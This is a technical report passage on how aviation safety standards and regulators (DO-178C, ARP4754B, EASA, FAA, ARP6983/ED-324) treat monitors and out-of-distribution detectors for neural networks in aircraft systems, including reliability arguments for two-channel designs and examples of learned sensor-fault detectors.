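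For software, the level determines how many objectives of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, the developer has to meet.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's own effect on a decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
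| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No set share |
| E | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Most of the objectives depend on written requirements, which developers trace to the code and test. This works poorly for a neural network. The same short loop of multiplications and additions processes every input, so a few tests can execute all of that code. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, perhaps millions of numbers, which no engineer derived from a requirement. A developer could therefore meet the level A coverage objectives with a network that misclassifies roads as runways. The industry's draft machine-learning standard is meant to fill this gap.

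### Sharing a hazard between a function and its monitor

An error in a monitored function causes harm only if the monitor also fails to catch it. ARP4754B therefore lets engineers treat the two as a group and lower the level of at least one of them. The FAA Software & AEH Conference's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) calls such a group a functional failure set. If two independent parts would have to fail together to cause a hazardous failure, engineers can choose between two allocations:

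- One part gets level B. The other gets the level that its own failure would call for, but no lower than D.
- Both parts get level C.

Cima and colleagues class a failure of their traffic-detection system as minor if the system warns the crew that it has stopped working, because the pilots can look out for other aircraft themselves. The failure is hazardous if the system stops without a warning while another aircraft is on a collision course. This requires errors in both the detector and the monitor that should have warned the crew.

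| Arrangement | Level of the traffic detector | Level of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No independent monitor | B | None |
| The monitor takes the full level | D | B |
| The detector takes the full level | B | D |
| They share it | C | C |

These levels deal with design mistakes, but the hardware must also make the hazardous failure "extremely remote". ASTM's *F3230-21* defines this as not expected in the life of any one aircraft, but possible a few times across all aircraft of the type. If the detector's hardware fails once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor has already failed in one in 10,000 of those cases, an unannounced loss occurs about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, a tenth of the limit for hazardous failures.

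Level D has only 26 objectives, so the maker of a neural network has an incentive to build the detector to level D and pair it with a level B monitor. The monitor must then detect, with level B rigour, when the network has missed an aircraft.

### The independence this requires

ARP4754B permits these reductions only if a single mistake cannot defeat both parts. Until April 2025, experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities discussed how to judge whether a design meets this condition. Their report, the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, concerns catastrophic failures but uses the same kinds of independence. Functional independence means the two parts have different requirements. Item development independence means engineers design and build them separately.

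Separate source code and compilers protect against coding mistakes, but not against a mistake in a shared requirement. QF72 had this weakness because different teams wrote the software for the two channels from one specification. The authorities say that writing the same requirement in a different format doesn't make it a different function. They also want assurance that a development error in the function can't disable the monitor or its response.

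*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case where the system's response was the problem. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The faulty rule for judging a computer's health disabled both fuel management and the low-fuel warning.

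Training data specify much of what a learned model should do. If the data contain no snow, or label some taxiways as runways, every network trained on them can have the same flaw. Training a detector with a different architecture on the same pictures is therefore much like giving a second team the same faulty requirements.

### The regress

If engineers add a monitor because they cannot fully verify a learned model, a monitor that is also a learned model has the same problem and needs a monitor of its own. Adding more learned monitors doesn't end this regress, and it increases false alarms. Three detectors that each independently reject 5% of good inputs would together reject about 14%.

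Cima and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in their 2020–2021 study for EASA and Daedalean. They accept that a monitor and a simple backup can be a valid solution where both are possible, but they do not think this can generally replace assurance of the network. If a monitor has to be very complex to detect the faults, they argue, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the function itself. Even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that the crew learn when the network fails, however often that happens.

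The study therefore calls for a high assurance level for the neural network, the tracking software and the OOD detector together. It states that adding a run-time assurance system of the kind described in ASTM's 2017 practice cannot reduce this level, and notes that EASA did not recognise that practice as an acceptable means of compliance. The public version omits the exact levels, and the study leaves open whether later work could justify some credit for such a system.

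The OOD detector checks that inputs in service come from the distribution that the engineers trained and tested the network on, because the network's statistical guarantees hold only if they do. If the detector fails, those guarantees may no longer apply, so it needs a statistical analysis like the network's own. On this view, the detector is part of the case for trusting the network, so having one is a poor reason to develop the network less carefully.

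### Why the failure probabilities don't multiply

A developer can multiply a model's error rate by its detector's miss rate to estimate the rate of undetected errors only if the detector's misses are unrelated to what makes the model fail. In that case, if the model is wrong on 10% of images and the detector misses 10% of errors, undetected errors would occur on 1% of images.

Suppose one image in ten shows haze. In haze, the model is wrong 91% of the time and the detector misses each error with a probability of 91%. On all other images, both figures are 1%. Each part still has an average failure rate of 10%, but the share of undetected errors is

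0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 8.3%.

Littlewood and Rushby give the general form of this result, from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = P_A · P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

P_A and P_B are the average failure probabilities of the two parts, and θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities on each kind of input. The covariance of θ_A and θ_B is positive if the inputs that make one part more likely to fail tend to do the same to the other. Testing each part separately gives the averages but not the covariance.

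A detector that reads the model's internal features is especially vulnerable, because anything that corrupts those features affects both the model and the detector. For example, the runway finder's box monitor caught about a fifth of the network's errors on clean images but only 6% in heavy noise, when the network made far more errors. A detector that reads the image directly doesn't depend on the model's features, but it may still share the model's training data and camera.

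### A monitor that might be perfect

Multiplication is legitimate in one case. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument with Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant in mind, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no faults.

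They call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when needed, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument goes as follows:

1. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
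3. Perfection is a fixed property of the design, so knowing whether the simple channel has it doesn't change the probability that the complex one fails on a particular occasion.

The system's failure probability is therefore at most p_A · p_B. This bound has no covariance term because p_B is the probability that a flaw exists at all, not the probability of failure on a given input.

In practice, engineers don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and a misunderstood requirement could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is

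10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

If an aircraft needed the protection once every 100 flight hours, this would allow 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, twice the hazardous limit. Even if the monitor were certain to be perfect, the common causes would still contribute 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The value of C is deliberately cautious, though, and they think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for some systems.

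Littlewood and Povyakalo offer another way to handle the uncertainty in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. If engineers are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸. Regulators may not want such numbers, since the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team says that fault trees should treat development errors qualitatively, without assigning them probabilities.

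Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to aircraft monitors, which they suggest engineers could verify mathematically or generate automatically from formal requirements. A learned OOD detector doesn't qualify, because any detector with a measured miss rate above zero is known to be imperfect. The probability of imperfection, p_B, is then 1, and the bound is just p_A, the failure probability with no monitor. Littlewood and Rushby say that one failure in the final testing invalidates the claim, and the developer has to replace the channel.

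A perfect monitor, in this sense, never misses a dangerous failure. A box monitor can correctly reject every value outside the box and still miss such failures, because the model can be wrong on familiar-looking inputs inside the box. The same range check could be perfect if the dangerous condition were itself defined by a limit, such as a maximum bank angle.

### Ways out of the regress

The most reliable way to avoid relying on the assurance of a learned monitor is to give the safety-critical job to one that isn't learned. Engineers can write requirements for a check that a taxiing aircraft stays within six metres of the centreline, and develop it to level A or B. The learned detector can then provide early warnings with no safety credit, as the autoencoder did in the 2020 taxiing demonstration. This approach requires a conventional way to recognise the danger, which isn't available when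 a camera has to detect people on a landing pad.

Simplifying the monitor also helps if the simple version still catches the dangerous cases. AP, Babu and John verified a sensor voter with a theorem prover in 2025. It comes close to the kind of monitor Littlewood and Rushby describe, though the proof assumes that faulty sensors are in the minority. For images, simple checks are easier to assure but often miss the dangerous cases, as the runway finder's brightness and edge limits did on images with frosted blur.

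Narrowing the learned component's task leaves less to assure. Cima and colleagues' network, for example, only has to find aircraft in single images. A detector could be trained to recognise only one hazard, such as a dirty lens. Engineers can then collect examples of that hazard and measure how often the detector misses it.

If a network is small and has few inputs, engineers can sometimes prove how it behaves over a whole range of inputs. Suppose a monitor receives e₁ and e₂, the differences in degrees between one vane and each of the other two, and calculates

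h = max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 2), score = 0.5h.

The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds 1. If both differences, e₁ and e₂, lie between 3 and 10 degrees, then e₁ + e₂ − 2 lies between 4 and 18, and the score lies between 2 and 9. The monitor therefore raises an alarm for every pair in that range, including pairs that nobody tested. If both differences are at most 1 degree, the score is 0 and the monitor cannot raise a false alarm. Larger networks need the same calculation layer by layer, and the bounds usually become looser with each layer.

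Writing down what to prove is the harder problem. Unlike "raise an alarm if the vanes differ by 3 degrees", the property "raise an alarm if the picture is unfamiliar" isn't precise. Once engineers have a property as precise as the one about the vanes, they may be able to program it directly and do without the network.

The remaining option is a fixed formula with only a few parameters set from data. Engineers can trace the formula to a requirement and check its code in the usual way. They still have to justify the parameters, but three thresholds are much easier to examine than a million weights.

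### Learned detectors of air data faults

Sensor faults should be a favourable case for a learned monitor, because the inputs are few and engineers can list many of the faults. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to do the job of a classical sensor monitor in *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022). The network receives 15 measurements, including airspeed, angle of attack, attitude, acceleration and position, each sampled once a second over the previous 30 seconds. The team arranged these as a small greyscale image and repeated it until it filled the input of VGG16, a network originally trained to classify photographs.

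The data covered 16.7 hours of flight from four aircraft, of which 67 minutes were real and the rest simulated. Li and colleagues added nine kinds of fault, such as a constant error of 5 to 10 degrees in angle of attack, extra noise, or a loss of half or more of the airspeed reading. This gave 111,965 images. They split the images into five groups and tested the network on each group after training it on the other four. After they removed redundant parts of the network, it identified the correct condition in 98.90% of cases and took 26 milliseconds to run.

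Such a network learns how different measurements relate to each other, so unlike voting, it could in principle detect when two frozen vanes agree with each other but not with the aircraft's motion. But 98.90% accuracy is weak evidence that it would be a reliable sensor monitor. If the 1.1% error rate also applied to healthy flight, one decision a second would produce about 40 wrong answers an hour. The accuracy figure also combines missed faults, false alarms and faults that the network detected but misidentified.

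The test may also have been easier than it looks. Each image covers 30 seconds, so an average moment of flight appears in more than 50 images. If the team assigned images to groups at random, the network would have trained on near copies of its test images. The faults were also large and simple. A constant offset doesn't behave like a frozen vane, whose error changes as the aircraft manoeuvres, and a 0.4-second spike would fall between the samples 60% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about the best way to repeat the image. The method preferred in the text averaged 97.15% in the table, while another averaged 98.44%.

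Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) report in *Augmented Imagefication* a similar accuracy of 98.7% for air data faults, using data from six combinations of aircraft and flight conditions. They ran their network on a Jetson Nano, a small low-power computer, which suggests that computing power is not the main obstacle. Their method uses inertial measurements as a reference for the air data. On QF72, one faulty unit corrupted both kinds of data, so such a monitor would need inertial data from a source that doesn't share the fault.

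### Airbus's data-driven formula

Airbus engineers took a more cautious approach to the unwanted control-surface oscillations described earlier. The certified A350 monitor relies on a model of each actuator. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System*, Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret (2016) call this monitor tricky to tune. The measured position it uses may already contain the fault, and the command may oscillate in turbulence even without a fault. Each type of actuator also needs its own model.

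They propose comparing the commanded position directly with the measured one, using

D = d · (ln(2 − ρ) + ln a).

Here d is the distance between the two signals over a short period, and ρ is their highest correlation after allowing for the actuator's delay. The factor a compares how sharply the signals vary and equals 1 if they match. If a healthy surface follows its command with a slight delay, ρ and a are both close to 1, so D is close to zero even during a large manoeuvre. In steady flight, noise can lower the correlation, but d is small. If a fault gives ρ = 0.5 and a = 2, the sum in brackets is about 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10, and D rises with the size of the oscillation.

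The monitor uses no neural network. Engineers choose the threshold and the length of the period from data, and each term has a meaning they can check. They first set the threshold high enough to keep false alarms acceptably rare, then find the smallest oscillation the monitor can still detect. If that oscillation is too large for the aircraft's structure, they adjust the threshold.

Goupil and colleagues tested false alarms on flight recordings and simulations, but measured detection only in simulation. In a recording, the flight control laws can't react to a fault added afterwards. This reaction matters a great deal at low frequencies, where the computer's attempt to correct the oscillation makes the command look like the faulty movement and so worsens detection. Li and colleagues added their faults after the flights and simulations, so their results omit this effect. On QF72, false angle-of-attack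 data changed the aircraft's pitch, and therefore many of the other measurements that a monitoring network would use.

Early results suggested that the formula could improve on Airbus's existing monitors, but the tests covered only several dozen flight hours. Even 50 hours without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.06 per hour, with 95% confidence. A decade later, Goupil's 2026 report for EASA still described certified practice as mainly conventional checks.

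## What do aviation authorities and standards bodies ask for?

The European authority, EASA, asks in its guidance for the ability to detect inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD), but leaves the required performance to each system's safety assessment. The American authority, the FAA, agrees on the evidence project by project. The joint industry standard is still a draft. Neither authority has announced a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for monitors of learned models.

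### EASA's monitoring objectives

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight, provided their models stay fixed after approval. EASA calls the objectives a first usable set rather than "definitive or detailed guidance", so they aren't law. EASA can still apply them to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, which records how the applicant will deal with a novel issue.

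EASA distinguishes two sets of operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) applies to the whole system and includes conditions such as geography and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for a constituent, EASA's term for the learned model together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For a landing system, the OD might include daylight approaches at certain airports, and the ODD might add limits on image brightness. EASA intends the ODD to guide both the choice of training data and "the monitoring of the data in operations".

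These objectives bear most directly on monitoring:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| CO-04 | Define how people will use the system, including its OD |
| DA-03 | Describe the constituent's ODD |
| SA-01 | Assess safety, including the effect of inputs outside the OD or ODD |
| SA-02 | Identify the data to record for checking safety in service |
| SA-03 | Set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that design assumptions still hold |
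| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence in the constituent's output |
| EXP-05 | Enable the system to "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" |
| EXP-06 | Enable it to monitor that its outputs are within specified performance boundaries |
| EXP-07 | Enable it to monitor that confidence in the outputs is within the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of the three monitors above |
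| EXP-18 | Give users training and procedures for what the ODD and confidence monitors may report |
| EXP-19 | Give users information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act |

For SA-01, EASA expects applicants to need one or more of three measures:

- A monitor that detects inputs outside the OD or ODD.
- Functions that let the constituent keep delivering its intended behaviour when an input is outside the ODD.
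- Functions that keep the wider system safe when an input is outside the OD.

Rejecting an input may therefore not be enough. If an image is too dark for the landing system's network but the approach is still within the OD, the constituent may need another way to calculate the aircraft's position. Outside the OD, EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its function, and expects alerts and procedures to keep the operation safe.

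EASA thinks monitoring these limits could be "a relatively simple task" when the input is a few sensor values, but "much more complicated" when it is images. It suggests that designers consider an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for images, but doesn't state how well the detector should work.

Limits on each value are also not enough to meet EXP-05, which covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs. A monitor can check the range from a single input, but checking the distribution takes many. Suppose the ODD permits haze and the designers expected it on 5% of approaches. If the model is wrong on 1% of clear images and 10% of hazy ones, its average error rate should be 1.45%. If haze instead affects 15% of approaches, the error rate rises to 2.35%, even though every image is still within the permitted range.

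EXP-06 and EXP-07 apply to outputs, so a system that monitored only its inputs would not meet the full set.

Writing the ODD is difficult. Werner and colleagues find that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD and a network design. Stefani and colleagues interpret EASA's guidelines as requiring proof that the evidence leaves no critical gaps inside the ODD. Such proof would support claims about the model's performance inside the ODD, but it wouldn't show that a monitor recognises all conditions outside it.

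### Who gets the warning

The end user, such as a pilot, needs to know about a problem first. EXP-19 calls for information that allows "appropriate corrective action in a timely manner" but sets no time limit, so the designer has to calculate one from the operation. The runway finder's approach lasts about 75 seconds at 140 knots, so a monitor that took a minute to confirm a problem would leave very little time for a go-around.

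EASA also expects systems to record data for three other groups. The airline uses the data to check that it is operating the system safely. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, uses it to look for unexpected behaviour and for changes in the inputs since the design was approved. Accident investigators use it to reconstruct what happened. The records should show when each deviation occurred, how severe it was, and the system's inputs and outputs.

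None of the objectives in the table requires a report to the authority every time an input leaves the ODD. European rules already require manufacturers to investigate service data and report potentially unsafe conditions.

These records could help engineers estimate how often a model receives unfamiliar inputs, a number missing from the earlier calculations. If the system also stored the images, engineers could look for inputs the monitor missed by searching the images later with better detectors or examining a random sample by hand.

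In its concept paper, EASA warns that poor reliability can damage users' trust so badly that they turn the system off, but it sets no limit on false alarms. A monitor that interrupted every tenth approach for no reason could meet EXP-05 and still lead users to turn it off.

### Where a number would have to come from

Under SA-01, applicants choose the performance metrics. If the safety assessment must be quantitative, those metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure will occur. The ordinary severity classes set the permitted frequency of each failure. As in the earlier calculations, the monitor's permitted miss rate therefore depends on how often the system receives inputs outside its ODD.

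EASA suggests one way to estimate the model's own contribution. Engineers measure its error on the data used to develop it, called the in-sample error, and add a margin for how much worse it might do on new data:

out-of-sample error ≤ in-sample error + generalisation gap.

If a model makes a dangerous error on 1 in 100,000 development images, and the analysis can show only that the error rate in operation is at most 1 in 10,000 higher, the safety assessment has to assume 11 errors in 100,000. Ten of those 11 come from the uncertainty. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is challenging. It also says that these error rates are averages. An average could hide a condition in which the model nearly always fails. The bounds also generally don't cover the unfamiliar inputs that an OOD detector is supposed to catch.

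EASA asks designers who duplicate a function to make it more reliable to take care that reliability actually improves, for example by checking that the errors of supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated. The same check would be useful for a model and its detector.

To limit the uncertainty, EASA will at first accept no learned constituent containing items at design assurance level (DAL) A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without labelled answers, it will accept only level D. An autoencoder normally learns from unlabelled images, so the level D limit would probably apply to one used as an out-of-distribution detector.

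Designers also can't lower the level of an item inside a constituent, so putting a model and its detector in the same constituent wouldn't justify developing either less carefully. If they are separate constituents, the safety assessment can give them different levels, but neither can have level A or B. A conventional monitor could still have level B, because the restriction applies only to learned constituents.

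### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposed rules based on this work, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) gives the consultation period as three months, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had still not responded to those comments.

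NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's public summaries of the first proposal give no detection rate or false-alarm limit for monitors.

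According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has asked for more transparency and objects to "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. A range check would meet this objection more easily than a detector that produces only an unfamiliarity score.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. This complicates EXP-18 and EXP-19, because both depend on someone being there to receive a warning and respond.

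A personal blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, which include three ideas relevant to monitoring:

- EASA treats the OD and ODD as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to written requirements. Nobody can trace a network's answer to a rule, but engineers can show that it arose under conditions the system was designed for. If a monitor wrongly accepts an input from outside the ODD, this argument no longer covers the answer.
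- If nobody is watching, an independent "operational oversight system" could take over some of the human's role. This would give a monitor far more responsibility than warning a pilot.
- An AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where its failure could have the most catastrophic effects. The argument resembles the one for accepting some harmful false activations from a ground collision avoidance system.

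In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how they will detect and manage data drift, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA sets no thresholds for acceptable answers.

### The joint industry standard

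The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on machine learning since 2019. Their draft standard is numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented to the FAA in August 2025, describes Draft 7 and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. An earlier SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

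The organisations missed that target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example applications are due in June 2027.

The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised models that don't change in service, up to level C. Taken literally, this excludes an autoencoder trained on unlabelled data, so a manufacturer could use the standard for a runway finder but not necessarily for its OOD detector. The issue also excludes human factors, and therefore much of the question of how to warn a pilot. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on that subject.

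For air traffic management, the draft standard extends one assurance level above EASA's initial limit. A developer could therefore follow it when building a ground system that EASA was not yet willing to accept.

SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers set requirements for performance and data quality at the system level, then show that the machine-learning constituent meets them. The 2025 slides don't mention ODD monitoring or OOD detection. Under this approach, an applicant could write a system requirement such as "detect 99% of images taken outside the ODD", but the 99% figure would have to come from the safety assessment.

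### The FAA's project-by-project approach

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, three engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describe EASA's approach as "standards-first" and the FAA's as "applications-first". The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets principles but no detailed certification rules. The agency wants to use existing processes where possible, begin with less critical functions, and approve fixed models before any that keep learning in service.

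The FAA settles new questions through issue papers, which record an agreement with an applicant about acceptable evidence. Collins Aerospace used one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm. It is assigned level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network's ODD, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then approved the issue paper, which set out how such evidence could show compliance.

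In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its ODD |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions |
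| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid input values |

The FAA defines any output for an input outside the ODD as unintended behaviour, even if the output is correct. This affects which rejections count as false alarms. Under this definition, the runway finder's ODD monitor was right to reject images from outside the approach cone, including those that the researchers counted as lost availability.

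The six characteristics don't require an input monitor. An applicant might instead show that another part of the aircraft prevents the model from operating outside its ODD. But if the applicant uses a learned detector, the FAA could reasonably ask for the same six kinds of evidence about it.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, evaluates methods of verifying and validating such systems. It covers work from September 2021 to September 2024 and is not certification guidance.

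### Where the manufacturers disagree

Bezzecchi and colleagues worry more about having to satisfy two authorities in different ways than about the difficulty of any one requirement. They warn that duplicated certification could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They want both authorities to recognise ARP6983/ED-324, as both already do with the existing software standard, and to accept each other's findings in the meantime. They also propose joint pilot projects and more published guidance on common applications.

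Both authorities helped develop the standard but have reservations about it. The FAA thinks it puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. EASA wanted it to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, reflect a wide range of industry practice, and be ready in time to support EASA's rules. EASA has since published its first proposal without a finished standard to refer to.

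The FAA's objection matters for an OOD detector because a team could document its training data thoroughly, follow every development step and still produce a detector that accepts most images with frosted blur.

Bezzecchi and colleagues advise manufacturers to build modular learned components that can meet the stricter authority's requirements, but they don't propose a common miss rate or false-alarm rate. For a monitor, their advice probably means giving it the capabilities EASA asks for, then measuring its performance as the FAA expects.

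### Which texts set a number

| Text | Numerical detection or false-alarm requirement | Monitoring capability | Role of the safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | None in the monitoring objectives | Asks for monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence | Sets the performance needed |
| NPA 2025-07 | None announced | No details in EASA's public summaries | No details in EASA's public summaries |
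| ARP6983/ED-324, Draft 7 | None in the 2025 presentation | Not mentioned in the 2025 presentation | Provides the basis for performance requirements |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | No general figure | No general requirement, but applicants must address behaviour outside the ODD | Helps set the evidence agreed for each project |
| Guidance on section 25.1309 | Limits for failures that affect the aircraft, not for a monitor alone | Not specific to learned models | Divides the limit among the system's parts |

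Aviation standards do set numerical requirements for some monitors, such as those in the satellite navigation receivers described earlier. A single figure is practical for these receivers because they all do much the same job and satellite operators commit to a maximum fault rate. Learned models do very different jobs, such as advising on altitude or finding a runway, so regulators would need a separate figure for each function.
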